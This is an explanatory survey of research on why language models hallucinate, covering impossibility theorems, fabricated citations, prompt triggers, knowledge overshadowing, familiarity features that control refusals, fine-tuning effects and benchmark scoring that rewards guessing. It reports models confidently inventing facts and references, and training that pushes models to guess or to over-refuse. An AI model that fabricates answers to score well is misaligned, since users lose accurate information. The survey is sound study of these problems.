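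Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict between validity and breadth. Once the generator learns that 0 belongs to K and −1 does not, it can identify K as the integers from 0 upwards. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that validity and full breadth are compatible for every countable collection if the adversary eventually labels every string as inside or outside K. They see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which marks some outputs as bad. However, the guarantee doesn't apply to real feedback, because it covers only a tiny fraction of possible outputs.

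### Errors that continue forever at a limited rate

Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow the generator only finitely many mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows infinitely many, as long as the generator is wrong in at most a share β of the steps in the long run. This makes a difference only for uncountable collections, whose members cannot all be put in a numbered list, because countable collections never require infinitely many mistakes.

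In one of their examples, the strings sit on a tree that splits in two at every node. The top node holds one string, each node on the second level holds two, each on the third holds three, and so on. A language consists of all the strings along one infinite path down the tree. Once the adversary reveals one string from a node, the generator can safely output the others in that node. It has to guess only when the adversary has used up the node, and the adversary can then take whichever branch makes the guess wrong. Using up 100 nodes takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, so by then the generator has made at most 100 mistakes, or about 2%. After 500,500 steps the figure is at most 0.2%, and it keeps falling toward zero even though the adversary can go on forcing mistakes forever.

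At the other extreme, the collection contains every infinite set of positive integers. The adversary reveals 1, the generator answers 7, the adversary reveals 8, the generator answers 10, and the adversary reveals 11. The adversary always names a number one higher than any that either player has used, so the generator is never right. As in the diagonal argument, the truth depends on the model's answers. For every β above 0 and up to 1, Panigrahi and colleagues also construct a collection for which the lowest hallucination rate a generator can achieve is β.

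Birthdays fit the second extreme if there are infinitely many people and each could have any birthday. Whenever the generator names a date for someone new, the adversary can later reveal a different one. If the dates were chosen at random instead of by an adversary, the generator would occasionally be right. The generator has to guess because it can't answer "I don't know" in this game.

A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a generator may repeat a few correct strings many times while most of its distinct outputs are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove a similar hierarchy for generators that are not allowed to repeat an output.

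### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to claims that hallucination is inevitable. A system could combine a calculator with a database of answers to questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and say "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers can avoid hallucinating, but they add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. That is true, though for the calculator this may be a world in which 3 + 8 is 12, so that its answer of 11 counts as a hallucination.

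A system that avoids all errors by abstaining must leave some questions unanswered even though a computer can find their answers, as Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. Suppose a system always responds with "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to questions of the form "Does this program print 'yes'?" A programmer can write a program that asks the system this question about the program itself. If the system answers "yes", the program prints "no". Otherwise it prints "yes". Either definite answer is wrong, so the system can avoid error only by responding "I don't know". The program then prints "yes", so anyone can find the correct answer by running it.

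Imamura's result covers mathematics too. In standard arithmetic, no computable system that always responds can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. This limit doesn't apply to a system that may run forever, since it can search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and respond when it finds either. It also doesn't apply to arithmetic with only addition, where an algorithm can decide whether any statement is true, given enough time. Imamura stresses that these are worst-case results and don't estimate how often deployed systems hallucinate.

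A model can in principle avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but a useful model has to recognize which questions it can answer, and current training often rewards it for guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and answered another 26% wrongly, according to figures Kalai and colleagues published in 2025.

### Unavoidable but rare

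Errors on infinitely many questions can also be extremely rare. Suppose people ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others hallucinates on infinitely many questions, but users will see an error only about once in every million questions they ask. Xu and colleagues offered their stronger theorem in answer to the objection that hallucination might be negligible, but the theorem doesn't rule that out, because it is about how many questions a model gets wrong and not how often people ask them.

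Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, even when the ground truth is uncomputable. Their proof assumes that the training answers are acceptable, that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions, and that there is enough data. The learner memorizes the training questions with their answers and returns an empty string for anything else. With enough data, it has already seen nearly every question it is likely to be asked, so the missing mass from the singleton argument shrinks towards zero.

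Enough training data can be an enormous amount. The question "What is language?" has 17 characters, and 26 letters and a space can form about 2 × 10²⁴ strings of that length, over 100 billion times the number of tokens in Llama 3's training data. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the truth, no method needs much less data than memorization in the worst case. Patterns in real language reduce the amount of data needed, but not for arbitrary facts.

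*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* objects that the result depends on a closed environment, in which test data are consistent with training data. This is a fair criticism of the result as a forecast, since people keep asking about new events and people. It is a weaker objection to Suzuki and colleagues' main point, that diagonal arguments can't explain the hallucinations users see. If those errors are common, their cause must be in the data or the algorithm.

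### What remains inevitable

These replies don't refute one sense of "inevitable", which is that no computable system can give a correct, definite answer to every question in a rich enough domain, such as standard arithmetic. This limit applies to all computer programs, including language models. A model can leave some questions unanswered, so the limit doesn't force it to state falsehoods, and it sets no minimum rate for models that do. The lower bound for calibrated base models does set a minimum rate, but only for models that have to keep fitting their training distribution.

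Neither limit accounts for DeepSeek-V3's wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, since a refusal would have been neither a hallucination nor difficult to compute.

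## How learned associations fill gaps in knowledge

The singleton theorem and the diagonal arguments concern how often a model must be wrong, not why its wrong answers are usually plausible. The dissertation titles that three chatbots invented for Adam Kalai would all suit a computer scientist, presumably because learned associations between people, topics and universities made those titles far more probable than other wrong ones. It is harder to explain why the chatbots gave titles at all instead of answering "I don't know".

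### Invented references

References to papers that don't exist are the best-documented case of plausible invention. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. A program looked up each title in two large databases of academic literature, then searched Google Scholar for those it had not found. Some real papers' titles never match because they are obscure or the program misread them, so the researchers counted only the increase in the rate of unmatched titles since before chatbots became common. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end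 of the year.

The names on fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than the names on real ones to match any known researcher, so the models often invented the people along with the titles. When the names did belong to real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more papers and 58.3% more citations than researchers named on comparable real references. This is consistent with a model picking names by how strongly it associates them with a field, because prominent researchers appear more often in training text.

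Some of the skew towards prominent researchers could arise even if models chose names evenly. The sample contains only the invented references that authors failed to remove, and people may be less suspicious of a famous name. But the real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers, which a failure to catch fakes doesn't explain. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites evidence that models favour highly cited papers more than human authors do.

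Fabricated references resemble real ones less closely in other respects. Zhao and colleagues found that they list fewer authors and less often follow the convention of putting the senior researcher last. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which audited 69,557 citations from ten models, also found fewer authors on the fabricated ones. A classifier given only the text of each reference could tell real from fabricated with a score of 0.876, where 0.5 is chance.

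In the same audit, requiring at least three models to agree on a citation raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models trained on similar text probably share the associations that make a reference look right, but so many titles would look equally right that different models seldom invent the same one. The wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai also varied.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* calls citation hallucination "induced, not intrinsic", because the models tested gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can't invent a reference in an answer that contains no references. A citation needs an author, a title and a year, and when asked for one, the model fills these in with whatever its weights make most probable. How often the result is false varies greatly between models. In tests by Walters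 and Wilder, cited in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

### Triggers in the prompt

In the toy corpus of birthdays, the model gave Goran the date that most often followed other names. A real prompt has many parts, and each has its own associations. In 2023, McKenna and colleagues showed how these associations can override the task. When they asked models whether one sentence followed from another, the answers depended partly on whether the second sentence was familiar from the training data and on how common its words were.

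Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, developed a method for finding which part of a prompt triggers a particular hallucination. They look for subsequences, which are tokens in their original order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence s of the prompt and a subsequence o of the output is

Ψ(o, s) = ln [P(o in output | s in prompt) / P(o in output)]

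Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of a model's outputs overall, but in 10% when the prompt mentions *The Lion King*, for which he composed music. The association is then ln 10, or about 2.3. An association of zero means the trigger makes no difference.

If the triggers act independently, their associations add up:

ln P(o | prompt) = ln P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s)

The model hallucinates when its learned associations favor a wrong continuation more strongly in total than the right one. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the prompt describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The right answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model continued with Elton John, who is English. Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" made Elton John more likely, even though it is not evidence that he is the singer described.

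The formula can't be exactly right, because three independent triggers as strong as *The Lion King* would raise a probability of 1% to 1,000%. Sun and colleagues present it as an intuitive picture, and it does distinguish two situations that lead to errors. In the first, one wrong association dominates, and the model gives the wrong answer with high probability. In the second, no association is strong, as with Goran's birthday, and the model chooses between right and wrong answers almost at random.

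To find a trigger, their program makes hundreds of variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. It searches for the subsequence whose presence most increases the chance of the hallucinated words. It then puts that subsequence into new contexts, including random tokens and unrelated sentences written by another model, and counts how often the same hallucination returns.

Subsequences half as long as the original prompt reproduced the hallucination in 46.5% of trials on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 42.5% on the much smaller Olmo-7B. The best of the older methods for finding influential tokens reached 19.8% and 27.5%. However, the Llama average includes 86.8% for questions with numerical answers and 29.0% for biographies. When a question has only a few possible answers, the model may repeat the same wrong one without any trigger, so the biographies are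 better evidence that the subsequences trigger the hallucination.

An example from Sun and colleagues shows how little context a trigger needs. They gave GPT-4o a link to a 2014 arXiv paper and asked for a summary. The model had no web access and described a different paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous work from the same year. The trigger was pieces of the web address and a few digits of the paper's number. GPT-4o named the Adam paper again when they placed similar addresses after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, or among random words in several languages.

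Olmo's training corpus is public, so Sun and colleagues could check whether the associations came from it. For each trigger, they computed the share of documents containing it that also contained the hallucinated words. The correlation between this share and how often the hallucination returned was 0.72. This supports their explanation, but the comparison doesn't adjust for how common the hallucinated words are. Very common words would appear in many documents and many outputs, whatever the trigger.

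An analysis of training in a simplified transformer suggests why common associations prevail over rare ones. How much training corrects an association depends on how far the model's prediction is from the data and how often the subsequence occurs. A rare subsequence therefore produces only a weak correction, even when the model's prediction for it is badly wrong.

### Common facts that override rarer ones

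A model can also give a common but wrong answer when the correct, rarer answer was in its training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training language models from scratch on artificial statements. Every statement was true by construction, so the models' errors could not come from false training data.

The statements came in pairs of groups that shared some wording. The data used randomly chosen tokens, but "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" illustrate the design. The shared word is "Happy", the distinguishing words are "New" and "Groundhog", and the answers are "Year" and "Day". If "Happy New Year" is much more common, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", an error Zhang and colleagues call overshadowing.

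They measured it by dividing the probability of the common answer after the rare prompt by its probability after the common prompt. If a model printed "Year" after "Happy Groundhog" 30% of the time and after "Happy New" 90% of the time, this relative hallucination rate, R, would be one third. They then varied how many times more often the common group appeared, a ratio they call P, from 2 to 100. The results followed

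R = α log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Increasing the ratio from 5 to 50 therefore raises R by as much as increasing it from 10 to 100. R also rose with the logarithm of two other quantities, the length of the prompt relative to its distinguishing part and the number of parameters in the model. The line can't continue forever, because a model that always gives the common answer to both prompts has an R of 1 and has little room to get worse.

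Zhang and colleagues used these curves to predict hallucination rates for existing models that they fine-tuned on invented facts about places, times and other topics. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, where predicting 54% for a true rate of 50% would be an error of 8%. The close match suggests that the pattern isn't limited to random tokens, although the fine-tuning data had the same paired design.

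The effect of model size is surprising, because larger models usually know more rare facts. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), named after a family of Polish language models, observes that models acquire knowledge of obscure subjects only with greater capacity and repeated exposure. The two findings are compatible if larger models store more facts overall but also more readily extend a strong pattern to similar cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to larger models compressing information more efficiently, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

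They also found examples in well-known chatbots. When they asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly answered that the cat had no chance of being alive. When they embedded the dead cat in a longer description of the box's contents, it answered 50%, which is the answer to the famous version of the puzzle. When they asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. "African" is one word among many, and the rest of the question points strongly to Bengio.

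In many such cases the network still contains the information needed for the right answer. Zhang and colleagues used a program that removed words such as "African" from the prompt, measured how the predictions changed, and then favoured the tokens whose probability depended most on the removed word. On one set of questions about overshadowed facts, this raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 41.4% to 65.0% without further training. The correct answers must already have had some support in the model's probabilities, but greedy decoding had picked the more common ones.

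### Wrong answers from models that have the facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether newer models also make errors about facts they can recall. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. In a simplified example, a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. A model that associates relativity with Einstein may choose him despite the word "not".

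Two separate questions, called probes, checked whether the model knew the deciding fact about each scientist. None of the models could search the web.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where the model answered both probes correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55% |
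| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53% |

Between 36% and 80% of the errors therefore occurred even though the model had the relevant facts. This doesn't mean that knowledge made little difference. With low thinking, Gemini answered both probes correctly for 97% of the questions, and chose the wrong scientist in only 2% of those cases. When it got at least one probe wrong, its error rate was 19%. Most of its errors came from facts it could recall simply because it could recall nearly all of them. (Gemini also helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the others.)

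When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare two profiles they were given, but had more trouble retrieving the right fact from their weights when a misleading association competed with it. Reasoning more before answering helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, but GPT only slightly.

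Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model in which the odds of the misleading answer depend on how often each association appeared in pretraining. To derive this, they assume that once the prompt has named the two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative plausibility. This is close to assuming that the language model will ignore the deciding fact. They acknowledge that a language model can avoid the errors if it has learned how the two cues interact.

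Hu and colleagues tested a simple version of the frequency explanation, that models are biased toward famous people, and their results contradicted it. They measured fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, and every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. They conclude that the relevant associations are between a person and a particular award, institution or field. This is plausible, but they could not count these associations because the training data are secret.

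This result is compatible with the finding that invented references name prominent researchers. A model inventing a reference has to generate a name, and famous names are easy to generate. In the scientist questions, the prompt supplies both names, and the model has usually learned more about a famous person, including the facts that rule that person out.

The second test used 500 everyday choices in which a common association suggests the wrong action. A well-known question of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These prompts contained everything needed to choose correctly, so missing facts about the world are an unlikely explanation for the errors.

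Other researchers have found similar errors. Simhi and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which could answer a question correctly sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty after a small change to the prompt. A medical audit from the same year attributed 64 to 72% of residual hallucinations in the models it tested to faulty causal or temporal reasoning. The probes used by Hu and colleagues give more direct evidence that the knowledge was present, because auditors have to infer what went wrong from the answer.

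Such errors are hard to catch because the model makes them with high certainty. Hu and colleagues tried three detectors based on a small Llama model's uncertainty on the scientist questions, and the detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.58, barely better than chance. Teaching a model to decline questions about unfamiliar people wouldn't prevent these errors either, because the people are familiar and the model has learned the facts about them.

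### How a network registers an unfamiliar name

Some research suggests that transformers tend to fill in missing facts, even though they could in principle detect the gap and decline to answer. Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that transformers impose more structure on their input as it becomes noisier, so meaningless input can still activate features that represent meaningful concepts. However, networks also carry a signal that indicates when the name of a person or thing is unfamiliar.

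In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that were active on one group and not the other. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four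 categories.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while asking the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline much less often. In one case, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a fictitious basketball player, but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature.

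The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, early layers collect the parts of a name into the vector at its last token, and later attention heads carry facts about the named person or thing from there to the position where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names. If little information arrives from the name, the rest of the prompt has more influence on the answer. This may be why the model still answers a question about an unknown player with something that would suit a typical player.

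### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how such features combine to produce a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which features activate or suppress others as the model answers a question. In one example, they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays and told the model to answer in one word. The model doesn't recognize the name, and the following steps lead it to decline:

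1. The chat format activates a group of features that promote a refusal. They are active by default, whatever the user asks.
2. The tokens of the unfamiliar name activate other features, which strengthen the refusal features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that promote the names of sports.
4. The refusal features outweigh the sports features, and the model begins with "I apologize".

The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him, which in turn activate features for known answers. The known-answer features suppress the refusal features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features during the question about Michael Batkin, the model stopped declining and named an apparently random sport, such as chess. It also guessed when they removed the chat format and had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the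 sport of", which it completed with "Pickleball".

This circuit can fail if the model recognizes a name but hasn't learned the requested fact. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The model declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too.

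Recognizing a name and recalling a particular fact are therefore partly separate processes. Recognizing the name can switch off the refusal before the model has recalled any fact, and the model then picks a title based on its association with the field. This might also explain the invented dissertation titles, if the chatbots recognized Kalai's name.

The experiments on Claude needed strong interventions, often well beyond the features' normal activity, and some failed. Activating the unfamiliar-name features, for example, did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

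### Tests in 2026

In a newer model, changing the familiarity signal did control refusals in both directions. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 4 12B by pushing its activations along a direction that tracks how familiar a name is. Pushing strongly towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about well-known names, while pushing the other way eliminated refusals for unknown and invented names. Without any intervention, the model declined to discuss a few well-known names, mostly ones with a weaker familiarity signal. Familiarity thus seems to be a matter of degree, as the weak activity for Karpathy's name also suggests.

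Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested more closely what happens when an intervention produces a refusal. The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 784 questions, and Kazei examined its activations just before the first token of each answer. These predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best prediction from the question alone. The advantage was 16.3 points for a small Gemma model, but too small to distinguish from noise for a Llama model.

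Shifting Qwen's activations along a particular direction made nearly all of its wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only about a third of them became actual refusals. The rest returned to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the words of a refusal, without changing its activations, had the same success rate. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the answer opens, not the knowledge behind it. An experiment that measures only the first token would therefore overstate how well the intervention prevents false answers.

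Kazei also looked for a feature specific to confabulation, the term Kazei prefers for hallucination, and found none that stood out. Wrong answers seemed to come from the ordinary process of answering, with a fact missing. Kazei studied only one small model, and another method might find such a feature, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. To invent a paper or a date, a network only has to fail to refuse, and its ordinary associations then provide the content.

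Qwen's refusals only loosely matched the gaps in its knowledge. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about events before its training data ended, and answered 102 of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The model seems to have learned to decline when a question mentions a recent date, which is a much easier rule to follow than declining whenever it lacks the knowledge to answer.

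*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* found an even wider gap between detecting an unfamiliar name and declining to answer. The models it tested gave 2,520 answers about athletes, including 42 athletes who don't exist and 42 about whom the models had no knowledge. Only two answers were refusals and one was hedged, yet the models' activations separated the unknown names from the known ones almost perfectly. A model's activations can mark a name as unfamiliar while the model still writes a confident biography, because this signal doesn't affect the answer unless training connects it to a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base version of Gemma 2, which suggests that pretraining produces the signal and post-training determines whether the model uses it.

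## How fine-tuning and grading reward guessing

A calibrated base model has to state some false birthdays, but post-training can teach a chatbot to decline instead. Developers can also teach a model to guess, either by fine-tuning it on facts the base model lacks or by rewarding correct answers and giving no credit for saying "I don't know".

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Suppose one example gives Goran's birthday, which the base model doesn't know. Training on this example teaches the model the date, but it may also teach the model to give a date whenever someone asks for an unfamiliar person's birthday.

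In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and took its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each set. They called a question HighlyKnown if the most probable answer was right every time, MaybeKnown if it was right only sometimes, WeaklyKnown if the model was right only in the random samples, and Unknown if it never gave the right answer. About 36% of the questions were Unknown.

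They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures and tested it on new questions. The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. The table compares accuracy at the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with accuracy after 50 passes, when the model had memorized every example.

| Fine-tuning data | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stop | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
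|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Only MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over Unknown examples, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered such questions reliably. In mixed data, the Unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped early, because the model had learned few of them by then. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown examples the model had learned.

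Wrong answers alone don't show whether a model has forgotten facts or learned to guess. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. When the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters, the predictions became even too. The model couldn't work out the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, so it lowered its loss by learning how often each letter was right. The toy model similarly fell back on common dates for Goran.

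Kang and colleagues also trained models on trivia questions. One model, trained on correct answers to unfamiliar questions, made up answers more often as the test questions became less familiar. A second, trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", gave that response more often instead. A third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned regardless of familiarity, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. Training on refusals therefore helps only if the refusals are paired with questions the model can't answer.

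### New facts that damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that when fine-tuning makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew, much of the loss is a form of forgetting. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed high.

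To find the cause, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak. With codes it fell by at most 4 points, even though the model learned the new facts perfectly in both cases. Mixtures of name and code gave results in between.

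Their explanation is that a network stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between the network's internal vectors for the two names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

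Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2 by penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities relative to a frozen earlier copy. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

These results don't rule out learned guessing. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly, while Kang and colleagues studied how a model responds to questions it could never answer. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can both teach a model to guess and make it get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

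### Removing what the model doesn't know

One remedy is to remove from the training answers any facts the model doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen 3 4B with 3,468 examples from an ordinary instruction dataset. A second model split each training answer into claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim passed if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of these claims passed. The second model then rewrote the training answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

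The researchers asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia page. After ordinary fine-tuning, 36.0% of claims were supported, compared with 56.2% after fine-tuning on the rewritten data. But the rewritten data also reduced the number of supported claims from 5,061 to 2,561 and increased refusals from 4 to 252.

FActScore, a widely used score for this task, rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but it counts every refusal as fully supported, so the 252 refusals contribute about 50 of the 76 points. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the score rose because the model refused more often, not because its answers were better at equal coverage. Most of the refusals were appropriate, since almost all concerned subjects on which ordinary fine-tuning had led to hallucination.

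### Reinforcement learning and confidence

GPT-4 became less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning, possibly because reward and cross-entropy favour different probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers that have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a correct answer earns one point, sampling with those probabilities earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, while always giving the likelier answer earns 0.6. Training on reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty. This is a simplified account, and OpenAI's measurements don't establish what caused the change.

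Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that never hallucinates should be poorly calibrated, because it has to depart from its training distribution. But the GPT-4 test measured a different kind of calibration, which is whether the model's probabilities matched how often its answers were right. When those probabilities stop matching accuracy, the model loses a useful signal of when to abstain.

Since 2025, the debate has centred on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of reasoning. In a manual check of 200 cases, most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. The paper suggests that rewarding only the final answer leaves these steps uncorrected.

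*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also made a model invent more tool use, so training on tools isn't the only cause. The paper concludes that strengthening chains of reasoning biases models towards confident but unfounded output. But school mathematics problems have answers, so a model trained on them never benefits from declining to answer, which could explain the result without any special effect of reasoning. *KARL* (2026) similarly reports that standard training on checkable answers tends to make models less likely to abstain, while methods that train abstention directly tend to make them refuse too often.

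Findings conflict on whether the rest of training can prevent this. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one study found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Another found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

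Figures from deployed models are also mixed. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published with GPT-5 in 2025, gives the share of factual claims that models got wrong when they could search the web. The rate was 12.7% for the reasoning model o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. The newer reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, had a rate of 4.5%, compared with 9.6% for gpt-5-main. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't determine the hallucination rate. These models differ in many other ways, so the figures can't isolate its effect.

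### Why a test-taker should guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has probability c of being right can expect

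c − L(1 − c)

points for giving it. This is positive only if c is greater than t = L/(1 + L), a threshold that goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. At a confidence of 0.6, the best choice depends on the penalty:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

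Giving t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive. For example, a penalty of 3 is equivalent to giving 75% credit for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its ten-point scale gives an unhelpful response 3 or 4 and a fair one with hallucinations 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, and that this makes hallucination persist after pretraining. They therefore want the main benchmarks to change, since a few separate hallucination tests would have too little influence.

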